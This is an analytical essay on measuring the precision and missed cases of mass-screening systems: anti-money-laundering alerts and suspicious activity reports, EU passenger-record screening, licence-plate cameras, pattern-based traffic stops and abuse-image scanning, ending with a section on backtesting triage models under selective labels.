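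The median also leaves out banks that don't record inquiries. And investigators can find a SAR in the government's database and use it without contacting the bank, which then has no record of that use, so the police may use far more than 4% of reports. In a later press release, the Bank Policy Institute nevertheless claimed that only about 4% of the 640,000 SARs "resulted in any follow-up from law enforcement". The institute, a trade body for large banks, wants lighter reporting rules, so a low figure helps its case. Its counts of alerts and SARs depend less on interpretation.

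The same survey covers sanctions screening, in which software compares customers and payments with the government's list of banned people and companies. The median rate of true matches was 0.00004%, or one in 2.5 million, and some banks had no true customer matches. It is unclear from the wording whether this is a share of everything the banks screened or only of the possible matches their software raised. If it is a share of everything, the figure is close to a base rate and is of little use for estimating precision. Sanctions alerts are easier to verify than money-laundering alerts, because staff can usually find out whether the customer is the person on the list.

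In Europe, the share of alerts that lead to a report varies widely by type of banking. Redhead cites a survey by the consultancy EY that put it at 14% in retail banking, 5% for corporate clients, 1% in wealth management and 0.2% in capital markets. A bank's overall figure therefore depends partly on which businesses it is in. It also matters who or what raised the alert. Redhead's interviewees estimated that 50–60% of alerts raised by staff lead to a report, compared with 2–10% of alerts from software.

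### Where the 95% figure comes from

Articles about anti-money laundering routinely state that 90–95% of alerts are false. *End the False Positive Alerts Plague in Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Systems* (Furst, 2017), a guest post on a software vendor's website, credits this range to a report by the consultancy PwC. Redhead gives a wider range, 70–95%, based on four consultancy publications. The oldest is a PwC report from September 2010, and the others, by EY, Bain and McKinsey, appeared between 2018 and 2020.

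Later articles repeat the figure without its original source. Thomson Reuters Regulatory Intelligence's *Anti-money laundering controls failing to detect terrorists, cartels, and sanctioned states* (2018), an opinion piece by an AML consultant, says "over 95 percent" of alerts are closed at the first review and about 98% never lead to a suspicious activity report, with no source for either number. *Solving the billion dollar banking problem*, by Sudan, an executive at a technology company, gives 95% and credits a legal journal. IBTimes UK's *The EU's Anti-Money Laundering Drive* gives "up to 95%" and credits "industry surveys". Articles that give this figure may all be repeating the same estimate, and they are often written by people who sell a remedy.

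The 95% figure is still roughly right for large banks that use conventional rules. The 2017 survey implies that about 96% of alerts did not lead to a suspicious activity report (SAR), if each SAR came from one alert, which is close to the 97% in Eddin and colleagues' data. But most of Redhead's interviewees put the share of false alerts at 80–90%, and two had seen systems in which 20–30% of alerts led to a report. The evidence supports the claim that most alerts end without a report, but a vendor can't assume that the share is 95% at every bank.

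### What the police do with the reports

US banks and other businesses filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2025, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025*. They also filed 21.5 million currency transaction reports, which are compulsory when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day, whatever the reason. Police and other agencies searched the database of reports 63.9 million times. About 61.4 million of those searches came from federal agencies that have connected the data to their own systems, and the other 2.5 million were made through FinCEN's search tool. The total is a poor measure of how useful the reports are, because an agency can search for the same name many times and find nothing.

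A better measure is how many investigations begin with a report. FinCEN gives this figure for one agency, the IRS's criminal investigation branch (IRS-CI). In fiscal 2025, 11.7% of the investigations IRS-CI opened began with a filing by a bank or other business, and 89.3% of those filings were SARs. IRS Criminal Investigation's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) lists 2,792 new investigations, so about 327 began with a filing and about 292 of those with a SAR. That is one investigation for about every 16,000 SARs, though IRS-CI is only one of the 464 agencies that can use FinCEN's search tool.

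In *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, a Cato Institute critique, Anthony (2026) argues that such numbers show the system doesn't work. He bases the 275 on an estimate of the total number of investigations, and he treats the 11.7% as the share begun by SARs alone. The corrected figure of 327 makes the system look hardly any better. His total of 28.7 million reports is more misleading, because three-quarters of them are cash reports, which banks file automatically and which were never meant to identify individual suspects.

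Anthony's best argument is that most of the reports seem to help only once the police already suspect someone, when they could get a warrant for the bank records. In fiscal 2025, 88.6% of the investigations that IRS-CI opened had at least one filing about the main subject, but only 11.7% began with one. He also recalls a former FinCEN director's story about learning that the FBI used the data. The director asked what for and was told it was a good place to find a suspect's verified name and address.

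Investigators use the reports in open cases. IRS Criminal Investigation's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* reports that agents searched the data in 94% of cases. Judge and Kashyap (2024) describe a survey by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, of more than 5,000 staff at six agencies. Of those surveyed, 72% had used the reports in existing investigations, and a majority at every agency had used them to start or assist new ones. The FBI arrested 5,957 people "tied to" reports in fiscal 2025, though FinCEN doesn't indicate how many of the arrests depended on them.

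A report can also reveal a suspect's account that an investigator didn't know about and so couldn't seek a warrant for. However, police can already send suspects' names to nearly 14,000 financial institutions through FinCEN. In fiscal 2025 they submitted the names of 6,883 people and companies and got 64,259 positive replies. To justify millions of reports, the database has to provide more than these requests do, such as a record of suspicions that arose before the police were interested.

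The 88.6% figure is weaker evidence than it looks because cash reports are so common. Two-thirds of the subjects had one, but many honest restaurant owners do too. The figure would be more informative if compared with the share of similar people not under investigation who also have a filing.

In FinCEN's survey of about 1,400 users, 86% of respondents said they had used the data to open a new investigation or examination, but that figure doesn't show how often they did so. An agent who opened one case in ten from a report would be counted in the 86%, so it could be consistent with the 11.7%, though Anthony thinks the two conflict. FinCEN warns that low response rates may limit the survey's usefulness.

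Better evidence would require agencies to record which reports they use. According to American Banker's *Justice Department must say what it does with SARs, GAO says*, the GAO found that they largely do not, so FinCEN cannot tell banks which reports were useful. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that law enforcement agencies had used FinCEN's portal to open about 5.4% of the cash reports filed from 2014 to 2023. Measuring how many SARs agencies open would be more valuable than another satisfaction survey.

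Europol's 10% estimate is almost a decade old and covers only reports of immediate value to investigators. Authorities kept most of the others for possible later use, so those were not necessarily worthless.

### What counts as a true positive

An alert system's precision depends on what counts as a correct alert. The table follows 100,000 alerts at a hypothetical bank. The middle rows use the survey's two 4% figures, and the figures in the other two rows are guesses.

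| An alert is correct if... | Correct alerts | Measured precision |
|---|---:|---:|
| staff escalate it after the first review | 10,000 | 10% |
| the bank files a SAR | 4,000 | 4% |
| the police follow up the SAR | 160 | 0.16% |
| a court convicts the customer | 20 | 0.02% |

The same software is 500 times as precise by the first definition as by the last. No row shows the share of alerts that concern real launderers, which is what precision should mean.

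Convictions are the most reliable evidence of guilt, but they understate the precision of alerts. The police lack the time to pursue most reports, and prosecutors may charge a launderer with fraud or drug trafficking instead. Cases also take years, so dividing this year's convictions by this year's alerts compares two groups of people.

Whether police use a report is a reasonable test if the aim is to help investigators. But police may use a report to rule someone out, or ignore a good one because they have other priorities. Banks also can't easily apply this test themselves, because a bank that submits a SAR typically "hears nothing more", as the American Bankers Association complains.

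That leaves the SAR as the usual standard, even though it records only a suspicion. One bank wrongly reported Bob Dole, the former Senate majority leader and presidential candidate. The number of SARs also depends on how worried a bank is about fines. If the bank in the table became more worried and filed 8,000 SARs instead of 4,000, its measured precision would double to 8%, even though the software had flagged the same people.

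A language model that sorts alerts and agrees with past SAR decisions has learned to predict what the bank's staff would report, including what they report out of caution. Its predictions may save them time, but its agreement with their decisions is weak evidence that it can recognise money laundering.

### Why the records say little about missed crime

Banks investigate the customers they flag and learn almost nothing about the rest, a problem that statisticians call selective labels. The share of dirty money that the authorities seize does not show how much banks miss. Judge and Kashyap cite estimates of that share from 0.2%, by the UN's drugs and crime office, to 1.1%, by Europol. The authorities know how much they seized, but the total amount of dirty money is largely conjecture. Even an accurate figure would not measure the sensitivity of banks' software, because a bank may have reported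 money that the police never seized. A system that scared most launderers away from banks would also leave little money to seize.

Missed cases sometimes come to light through voluntary disclosure. In 2009 the US tax service offered reduced penalties to people who disclosed secret offshore accounts. Over the following years, more than 100,000 taxpayers came forward under this and related schemes and paid more than $11 billion. This shows that a great deal had gone unnoticed. But much of the money was in foreign banks that American monitoring software did not cover, so the disclosures are better evidence about gaps in coverage than about the quality of the alerts.

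A bank can learn more from suspects whom someone else has found. The Wolfsberg Group's *Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part I* recommends studying SARs that began with a referral from front-line staff, to see what the software overlooked. The police requests sent through FinCEN could serve the same purpose. The bank would count how many of the named customers its software had flagged before the request arrived. The Thomson Reuters piece claims that these requests often expose accounts the bank had failed to detect or investigate. The count would probably still overstate how well the software detects suspects, because the police find some of their suspects by reading SARs.

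Banks usually run a much narrower test, in which they lower the threshold of an existing rule by, say, 10% and check whether the extra alerts contain anything suspicious. The Wolfsberg Group doubts that such small changes will reveal much. The test can find a launderer who moved slightly too little money to trigger the rule, but not one using a method that no rule covers.

### Why banks report too much

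US filings of suspicious activity reports (SARs) grew from just over 60,000 in 1996 to 280,000 in 2002, 1.7 million in 2014 and 4.8 million in fiscal 2025. Part of the growth came from requiring other businesses to file too, but banks also file far more than they used to. Judge and Kashyap point out that it's impossible to tell from the available data whether this reflects more fraud, better detection or reports that banks file to protect themselves.

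The economist Előd Takáts offered an explanation for defensive reports. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, models a bank that handles a transaction which may or may not be money laundering. The model works as follows:

1. The bank can pay to monitor the transaction. If it does, it sees an imperfect signal, which is either suspicious or reassuring.
2. The bank then decides whether to file a report, which costs it time and money. It cannot convey in the report exactly how suspicious it is, so the government sees only whether it filed one.
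3. The government decides how hard to investigate.
4. If the government uncovers laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank. It never fines a bank for a useless report.

Monitoring and reporting cost the bank money, while the benefit of catching launderers goes to society, so without a fine the bank would do neither. A moderate fine makes the bank monitor and report only the suspicious transactions. A very large fine makes it report everything, because even a reassuring signal leaves some chance of laundering. The bank files a report whenever

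*probability of laundering × chance that the government uncovers it × fine > cost of a report*

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 transactions are laundering and that the bank's signal is right 90% of the time. It will flag 1,080 transactions, of which 90 are laundering. The 8,920 it doesn't flag will include the other ten.

| The bank reports... | Reports | Laundering among them | Share of reports that are correct |
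|---|---:|---:|---:|
| only suspicious transactions | 1,080 | 90 | 8.3% |
| everything | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

Suppose a report costs $1,000 and the government has a 5% chance of uncovering laundering that the bank did not report. Once the fine exceeds about $18 million, the bank will report even the transactions that look legitimate. The reports then include all 100 laundering cases, but they no longer help the government decide where to look, because only 1% of reported transactions are laundering, the same share as among all transactions. In the model, prosecutions fall back to the level they would reach with no reports at all. Society is worse off than with no fines, because the bank has paid for monitoring and paperwork that give the government no useful information.

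Takáts concludes from this that governments should lower fines when they become too high. He also argues that they should fine banks less as laundering becomes more harmful, because governments will then investigate harder and banks will already have more reason to fear being caught. He proposes charging banks a fee for each report, since every extra report makes the others less informative. The government could return the money to the industry as a whole, so that banks would still have a reason to limit their reports without bearing a new tax.

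The model depends heavily on the cost of a report, which banks and regulators dispute. Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report* gives the Bank Policy Institute's estimate of 21.41 hours per SAR and FinCEN's of 1.98. Software that drafts SARs should reduce the cost, whichever estimate is right. If the cost in the example fell from $1,000 to $100, a fine of only $1.8 million would be enough to make the bank report everything. Takáts warned in 2006 that new technology could encourage over-reporting in this way.

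The early American evidence fits the model. FinCEN's fines for neglecting SARs rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Filings by banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000 and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004, while money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999, then declined. But these are only a few national trends, and prosecutors may have had other priorities after the attacks of September 2001.

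Evidence from Italy is more careful and more encouraging. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, used confidential data on inspections and reports to compare changes in reporting at inspected banks with changes at other banks. Banks filed more reports after an inspection, particularly if the authorities then took action against them, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This is evidence against the idea that pressure on banks produces only low-quality reports. It doesn't refute Takáts's model, in which pressure improves reporting until it becomes excessive, because Italian banks may not have reached that point.

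Extra reports probably also do less damage than the model implies. A real SAR contains a written account of what the bank saw, so police learn more from it than the fact that the bank filed one. Investigators who search a database by name also don't have to read most of the reports in it. Judge and Kashyap suggest that better technology could make even weak signals useful, in which case more reports might be worth having. But more reports would also put more innocent customers on file as suspects.

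Regulators' expectations push banks in the same direction as fines do. FinCEN has penalised a US bank for capping its alerts at what its staff could handle. The Wolfsberg Group, whose member banks have their own interest in lighter rules, complains that banks judge their monitoring by the number of alerts and the ratio of alerts to SARs, which measure how much information there is, not how useful it is. It would prefer banks to rely on feedback from the authorities. Where they get none, it suggests checking whether a report deals with a complex case, a network of accounts or a crime the government has made a priority.

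The group also objects to the expectation, known as "no SAR left behind", that a new monitoring system must catch everything that led to a report under the old one. A bank that filed thousands of defensive SARs would then have to choose a system that keeps producing them and reject a language model that correctly dismissed those cases.

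## What records show about state and platform screening

Police forces, border agencies and technology companies also screen whole populations, and a few of their counts are public. A useful count includes how many people were screened, flagged and confirmed, and who confirmed them, because "confirmed" may mean only that a traveller is the person on a list, or it may mean that customs officers found heroin in his suitcase.

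### Air passengers in the European Union

Airlines flying into or out of the EU send each passenger's booking details, the passenger name record (PNR), to a national screening unit one or two days before departure. The record may include the route, payment method, travel agent and baggage. The unit's software checks the passenger against databases of wanted people and compares the journey with preset criteria, which might flag someone taking a longer and more expensive route than a tourist would choose. Staff must review every match before passing it to the police, customs or border guards.

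The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2020), which accompanied a review of the system's first two years, gives EU-wide rates. In 2019 the software flagged 0.59% of passengers, and staff passed on 0.11%. For every million passengers, the software flagged 5,900, of whom staff cleared 4,800 and passed on 1,100. In 2018 the rates were 0.25% and 0.04%. Staff rejected more than 80% of the matches in both years. According to *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court*, by the digital-rights network EDRi, five out of six flagged passengers were wrongly identified.

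Some countries have released figures. The German figures come from the Bundestag's paper on passenger data, *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025*, an earlier Bundestag paper, and a heise online news report, *BKA*. The Austrian figures come from *An Explainer on the Base Rate Fallacy and PNR* by epicenter.works, a digital-rights group that opposes the system.

| | Records screened | Matches | Passed on or confirmed by staff | What happened next |
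|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Germany, 2022 | 424.3 million | 441,608 | 87,845 | officers met 19,827 people at the border |
| Germany, 2024 | 548 million | 207,409 | about 90,000 | 1,525 arrests |
| Austria, early 2019 | 7.6 million | about 490 a day | 51 | airport staff intervened in 30 cases |

In Germany, the share of matches that staff upheld on review rose from 20% to 43% in two years. Staff passed on about the same number of people each year, so the change came almost entirely from fewer false matches, even though the number of records grew by 29%. Better matching software or cleaner data from the airlines could explain this. Either way, precision at this first step of passenger screening can change.

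Austria's confirmation rate looks far lower. At 490 matches a day, the software would have produced about 40,000 in three months, and staff confirmed roughly one in a thousand. The Austrian software is unlikely to have been hundreds of times less precise than the German software. The Austrian unit had only just started work, and it may also have counted a match as confirmed only when there was a reason to act on it.

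The German figures are also easy to misread because one passenger can generate several records. The paper on 2022 divides the 19,827 people met at the border by the total number of records and concludes that 0.005% of passengers were of interest to the police. In 2024, 548 million records concerned about 153 million passengers, or 3.6 records each. If the ratio was similar in 2022, the correct share was about 0.017%, which is still tiny but more than three times the paper's figure.

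None of these columns shows how many flagged passengers were criminals. German police databases also list witnesses, possible victims and people whom officers should refuse entry or quietly observe. A missing witness, for example, is a correct match but not a suspect. The arrest rate, 1.7% of the cases passed on in 2024, therefore understates how often the matches were useful, and the 43% does not measure guilt. Banks have the same problem with suspicious activity reports, although a reviewer of passenger matches can at least determine whether two records describe the same person.

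#### The figure of 500,000 false positives

Critics of EU passenger screening often cite an estimate that it will produce 500,000 false positives a year. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (Wernick, Söderholm and Medlar, 2025), which centres on a survey of Finns, repeats this estimate. The figure comes from a calculation rather than a count of actual cases. It assumes that the software is 99.9% accurate and takes 0.1% of 500 million passengers.

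The Commission's rates suggest that the assumed error rate was too low. In 2019 staff rejected matches for 0.48% of passengers, nearly five times the assumed rate. With 500 million passengers, that would be 2.4 million false matches before review. After review, the units would pass on about 550,000 people, some of them correctly. The modelled figure therefore understates how many people the software wrongly flags, and it doesn't measure how many innocent people the police go on to question. The harm also differs between the two stages, since most of the 2.4 million would never learn that a clerk had looked at their booking, while someone the unit passes on may face long questioning at passport control.

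#### What the EU's highest court required

The Belgian Constitutional Court asked whether this system was compatible with fundamental rights. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the PNR Directive but read it narrowly. According to the Court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), governments must limit their powers to what is strictly necessary. They may screen all flights within the EU only if they face a genuine terrorist threat that is present or foreseeable. Wernick and colleagues explain that without such a threat, a government may cover only particular routes, travel patterns or airports where it has some indication that screening is justified.

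The Court also ruled out self-learning systems "capable of modifying without human intervention or review" the assessment process, the criteria or their weights, in a passage quoted in *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a commentary on the judgment. The Court gave opacity as a further reason, because if nobody can establish why a program flagged a passenger, the passenger can't effectively challenge the result in court.

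The first objection may not apply to a language model with fixed weights, because it doesn't change its own criteria. The second probably does, because a model can write a fluent explanation of why it flagged someone, but the explanation helps a court only if it gives the real reason. Wernick and colleagues cite the view that an explainable system under human control could comply. They also note that the EU's later AI Act permits self-learning systems in law enforcement under certain conditions, though the Court's limits may still prevail.

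The Court relies mainly on human review as a safeguard. Member states must give reviewers clear and precise rules. The unit may not pass on a match unless it reasonably suspects that the passenger is involved in terrorism or serious crime, and it must withhold any match it believes to be discriminatory. Wernick and colleagues object that neither the directive nor the Court dealt with the base-rate problem, and that the Court never defined a true positive. They call the resulting safeguards a "legal fiction".

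German staff rejected more than half of the matches against a list in 2024 and four-fifths in 2022. A reviewer who sees two different dates of birth can reject such a match in seconds. Matches against travel criteria are harder to review. A reviewer can confirm that a passenger took a strange route, but the software already found that, and the booking rarely explains the route.

### Licence plates on a list

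Roadside cameras raise the same problem in a simpler form. They photograph each passing car, read its licence plate with software, and alert the police if the plate is on a list of stolen or wanted vehicles. TechSpot's *One California town found Flock's license plate cameras were wrong* (2026) reports that Flock Safety, a major supplier, serves about 6,000 American communities and processes about 20 billion vehicle scans a month.

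Flock's license plate cameras sent police in Roseville, California, 1,427 alerts in 2023 and 2024. The department found that the software had misread the plate in 71% of them, or about 1,013. Techdirt's *California Town Says Flock Cameras Misread License Plates 71% Of The Time* (2026) reports these figures from police records that Business Insider obtained. Precision was at most 29%, and may have been lower because a correctly read plate can be on the watchlist by mistake.

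The headline is wrong, though, because the cameras misread the plate in 71% of alerts, not 71% of all plates. Suppose that ten million cars pass the cameras, that the software misreads 1% of their plates, and that one in a hundred of those misreadings matches a plate on the list. The misreadings produce 1,000 false alerts. If the software also correctly reads the plates of about 400 listed cars, 71% of the alerts are misreadings, even though the software reads 99% of plates correctly. Nobody can work out Roseville's actual false-positive rate without knowing how many cars passed the cameras.

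Flock says its cameras correctly read more than 96% of plate *characters* in optimal conditions. A standard California plate has seven characters, so if errors were independent, 96% accuracy per character would mean reading the whole plate correctly only about 75% of the time.

Flock blamed Roseville's unusual setup. The city had its cameras photograph only the backs of cars to avoid recording faces, and it used older hardware mounted higher and farther from the road than the company recommends. Flock says the cameras have since improved a lot, but the police dispute this. Roseville's 71% therefore doesn't represent every town, but it shows how much worse cameras can perform in use than in good conditions.

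Some of the errors were also systematic. The software misread one driver's plate at least six times, each time reading a 9 as an 8. He is likely to be flagged again, like the restaurant owner who keeps depositing cash.

No one in Roseville was stopped because of a misreading. Officers there must verify the plate before they act, a rule that California doesn't impose on other departments. There were only about two alerts a day, and checking one means comparing a photograph with a few letters and numbers. A precision of 29% or less was tolerable because the officers' check took little effort and used better information than the initial alert. This arrangement can fail when there are too many alerts. According to Carscoops' *Oakland Police Got So Many Stolen Car Flock Alerts* (2026), police in Oakland received so many stolen-car alerts that they turned them off.

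Checking the plate by eye doesn't catch the error when the list is wrong. TechSpot reports that an internal audit in Los Angeles found police had pulled over 161 innocent people in two months, mainly because other jurisdictions had supplied outdated or inaccurate data. Techdirt's *Expansion Of Flock Camera Systems Is Leading To Even More False Positives* (2026) describes an error involving New Jersey plates, some of which have two digits printed in smaller type. Whoever reported one such plate stolen left those digits out. The cameras skipped them too, so every car whose plate began with 34 and ended with DTM looked stolen. Police in Minnesota tracked a journalist's borrowed Range Rover for days before four police cars boxed it in, and the system was tracking four other cars with similar plates that week.

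An officer who compared the Range Rover's plate with the list would have found that they matched, except for two small digits missing from the list. The camera's reading and the list contained the same mistake, so checking one against the other couldn't reveal it.

### Driving patterns that look suspicious

In *Police Are Increasingly Pulling People Over*, an article for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Stanley (2026) describes newer software that doesn't need a list and searches the camera records for suspicious journeys. He calls this a shift from investigating suspicious vehicles to generating suspicion where there was none. In *Police using AI to flag 'suspicious' drivers who haven't broken law*, Greenwood (2026) points out that the cameras have legitimate older uses in finding stolen cars and following up leads.

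The best-documented programme is the US Border Patrol's. The Associated Press reported in November 2025 that the agency was monitoring drivers across the country and asking local police to stop those whose travel looked suspicious. In one case, police stopped a driver for a small furniture-moving company who had travelled from South Carolina to about 100 miles from the Mexican border. They found nothing illegal in his truck, but arrested him on suspicion of money laundering because he was carrying thousands of dollars in cash, which they seized.

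Stanley collects several other cases. An officer who said he was with the FBI stopped Grace Knowles, a woman in her twenties on a road trip, and told her that her plate showed "suspicious travel patterns". He doubted that she had been in New Orleans because the cameras hadn't recorded her there, and relaxed when she showed him a pamphlet from a whiskey museum. Alek Schott, who sells oilfield supplies, drove from Houston to Carrizo Springs and back the next day. A deputy stopped him near San Antonio, saying he had drifted out of his lane, but dashcam footage showed that he hadn't. According to Reason's *Mass Surveillance Is Powering a New Era of Pretextual Traffic Stops* (2025), officers held him for over an hour while they searched his truck. They found nothing, and a Texas jury later sided with him.

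An officer can check a license plate match by looking at the car, but there is no similar check for "suspicious" driving. Schott did make the journey, and the camera records didn't show why. Without the quick second check that protected drivers in Roseville, police use a roadside search, which is burdensome for everyone and humiliating for the driver.

These cases don't show how often the software is wrong. Stanley says such stops are spreading, but his evidence is individual cases, and innocent people are more likely than smugglers to complain to the ACLU. The officer who stopped Knowles told his own stories about people his team had caught carrying large sums of money. Measuring the error rate would require a count of every driver the system flagged, every resulting stop, and what each search found. The Institute for Justice, which represented Schott, said the same county had put thousands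 of other drivers through the same routine, so there should be plenty of outcomes to examine.

The way police record these stops may make it impossible to count how many alerts lead to fruitless searches. Officers often cite a minor traffic offence and leave out the alert. In *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions*, Laperruque (2026) observes that the real reason came out only when drivers asked questions or went to court. If an officer records only "drifted out of lane", an auditor can't connect a fruitless search to the software that prompted it. Laperruque also cites a 404 Media report that teams at the Department of Homeland Security flag people for stops and searches because of their "financial activity patterns". The nurse with the inheritance might then be stopped because of her bank transfers.

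### Private messages and conversations with AI

Technology companies scan messages and uploaded files for images of child sexual abuse. One method compares each file's digital fingerprint with those of known images. Another uses a classifier to predict whether a new image shows abuse. American companies report what they find to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which forwards the reports to police around the world.

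The police counts suggest much higher precision than any of the banking figures. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office received 205,728 such reports in 2024 and judged 99,375 of them, or 48%, not to be criminal under German law. Figures obtained by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties show that Irish police received 4,192 reports in 2020, confirmed 852 (20%) as child abuse material and classed 471 (11%) as definitely not abuse material. Because the other 2,869 were in neither group, it is accurate to say both that four out of five Irish reports were unconfirmed and that only one in nine was clearly wrong.

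Not every non-criminal report is a software error. Some reports start with a complaint from another user, and an image can be illegal in one country and legal in another. The counts also leave out false alarms that companies removed before reporting. They don't include the number of messages scanned, so no one can calculate a false-positive rate from them.

Supporters of scanning reply that a report can lead police to a child who is being abused now, and that the chance of rescuing a child would justify looking at each report even if a far smaller share were correct. That is a good argument for reading the reports that arrive, but it doesn't settle whether companies should scan everyone's messages, because all users lose privacy, including the vast majority who are never flagged. A wrongly flagged parent may also face far worse than an inquiry that finds nothing.

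AI companies have begun to make similar referrals. OpenAI sent NCMEC 75,027 reports in the first half of 2025, up from 947 in the first half of 2024. More users, more uploaded images and more thorough scanning could each have contributed, so the rise is poor evidence that abuse increased eightyfold. The company also said in 2025 that it might refer a user to the police if human reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. The number of reports sent is not enough to judge such a system. One would also need to know how many conversations the software flagged, how many of those the reviewers escalated, and what the police found.

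### Missed cases, deterrence and secrecy

Operational counts are a good measure of workload. German staff had to review about 570 passenger matches a day in 2024. At an assumed ten minutes each, that would take about 20 full-time employees, a modest team for 153 million passengers. If the software had flagged passengers at the EU's 2019 rate of 0.59%, it would have produced about 900,000 matches that year, and reviewing them would have taken nearly 90 employees.

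Like bank records, these counts include little information about missed cases. Techdirt reports that Roseville's cameras failed at least twice to produce a record of a criminal suspect's vehicle when officers needed one. The police learned of these failures because they already knew whom they were looking for, and two failures are too few to estimate how often the system misses cars.

In its review, the Commission answers the question with examples of success. In one, preset criteria picked out a previously unknown passenger with 4 kg of heroin, after staff had learned what to look for from the arrest of other smugglers. This is evidence that the method can find people whom a list would miss. But the review doesn't give the number of innocent passengers who met the same criteria, or of smugglers who didn't meet them.

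Deterrence is even harder to measure. The number of matches falls if passenger screening deters traffickers from flying, but it also falls if they learn to book tickets that meet none of the criteria. The Commission acknowledges that criminals change their routes and that staff must update the criteria in response. A drop in arrests could therefore mean either that screening is deterring traffickers or that they are evading it.

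Better counts may not come soon. The European Commission's *Passenger name record (PNR)* lists no review of the directive since 2020, though an evaluation is under way. Meanwhile, the EU is building a central router for passenger data and studying whether to extend similar screening to sea and land travel.

Secrecy limits the evidence further. Finnish law keeps the detailed workings of the screening software secret, Wernick and colleagues report, so a passenger may learn what data the authorities hold but not how the software used it. A smuggler who knew the criteria could avoid them, but a government could publish the number of matches and their outcomes without revealing them. Germany's government has partly done this in reply to questions from opposition members of parliament. Intelligence agencies release even less. Much of what outsiders know about SKYNET, the NSA's program for picking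 out suspected terrorist couriers from phone records, comes from leaked slides.

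## What tests on past cases can and cannot show

Before using new software on live records, a bank or agency usually tests it on old cases with known outcomes. These tests are cheap and harm nobody, and most of the published evidence on machine-learning triage comes from them. They measure fairly well how closely a model's results match past decisions about people already under suspicion, but they are much weaker evidence of how the model would perform on everyone else.

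### Training on old alerts and scoring later ones

The developer sorts old alerts by date, trains a model on the earlier ones, and has it score the later ones with the staff's decisions withheld. Eddin and colleagues did this in 2021 with about half a million alerted transfers, covering roughly a year at an undisclosed bank. They trained 50 models on the oldest 60% of the data, used the next 10% to pick the best one, and tested it on the most recent 30%. With added information about who pays whom, the model removed 80% of the false alerts and kept over 90% of the suspicious accounts.

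If a bank has 100,000 alerted accounts and 3,000 of them are suspicious, such a model would close about 77,900 alerts, including up to 300 suspicious ones. At one in 260, a manager who glanced through the closed alerts would probably see nothing wrong. If the police would have followed up 4% of the lost reports, the median in the Bank Policy Institute's survey, the bank would lose about 12 useful reports and spare its staff 77,900 reviews. Many people would accept that trade, but the lost cases may not be typical. A model trained on past reports tends to drop the cases that look least like them, which could include those of the most careful launderers, and it would probably give the same customers low scores again next month.

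In a test at the Norwegian bank DNB, published in 2020, a model cut manual reviews by 51% and detected 80% of suspicious cases, according to *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025), a review of compliance technology. This result is less impressive than the other bank's, but the two banks' data differ too much to rank the models.

Few newer tests use real bank records. Torres and colleagues attribute this to confidentiality, which has pushed researchers towards synthetic data. One exception is *Detection, Attribution, Narration*, whose money-mule detector was trained on real accounts in 2025 and tested on data from later weeks. *Detecting Complex Money Laundering Patterns with Incremental and Distributed Graph Modeling* (2026) uses one real and one synthetic data set. Its authors think labels are so scarce and subjective that learning from them is "almost infeasible".

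### Customers nobody investigated

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named selective labels in *The Selective Labels Problem*, using bail as their example. If a judge detains a defendant, the court never finds out whether he would have missed his trial, so the records can't show whether the judge was right to detain him.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting the same problem at a small-loans company. When the software disagreed with a loan officer's decision, D'Amour could check whether the borrower repaid only if the officer had approved the loan, because refused applications had no repayment record.

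A bank is missing outcomes for the customers its old rules never flagged. Suppose a new model flags 10,000 customers. The old rules had flagged 6,000 of them, and staff reported 300. Nobody investigated the other 4,000. The model's precision, measured by reports, is 3% if staff would have reported none of those 4,000 and 43% if they would have reported all of them. The bank cannot narrow that range from its old records without an assumption about the 4,000.

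Many tests assume that customers who were never flagged are innocent. Jensen and Iosifidis report that the DNB data included 16,192 transactions the bank's system had never flagged, and that the researchers treated them all as legitimate. Nearly all of them probably were, but if the model had correctly flagged one as laundering, the test would have counted it as a false positive.

Selective labels can therefore make a model's precision look too low, and they usually make its sensitivity look too high. If a bank's rules catch only half of its money launderers, a triage model that keeps 90% of those catches 45% of all the bank's launderers.

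Jensen and Iosifidis give two conditions under which a model trained only on flagged customers could still judge the rest. First, among customers whose data look the same, those the old system flagged must be no more likely to be launderers than those it didn't. Second, the old system must have had some chance of flagging every kind of launderer. Fixed rules fail the second condition, since a scheme that no rule covers never produces an alert. Random checks on unflagged customers would supply the missing cases, but old records seldom include such checks.

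### Labels that copy the staff

Even for customers whom staff did investigate, the label is only the staff's decision. Suppose 1,000 alerts include 40 launderers, and the staff report 50 customers, 30 of them launderers and 20 innocent. The table compares a model that copies the staff exactly with one that flags only the 40 launderers.

| Model | Precision in the test | Sensitivity in the test | True precision | True sensitivity |
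|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Copies the staff | 100% | 100% | 60% | 75% |
| Flags exactly the 40 launderers | 75% | 60% | 100% | 100% |

A developer who trusted the test would throw away the perfect detector.

Convictions would make better labels, but *AMLgentex* (2025) notes that banks rarely hear of them promptly. In *Beyond Defensive Reporting* (2026), a Norwegian insurance study, the insurer opened a money-laundering investigation only after a fraud investigation had raised suspicion. If the fraud investigators cleared a claim, the study labels it "legitimate", although nobody had investigated it for laundering.

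### Test sets with too many launderers

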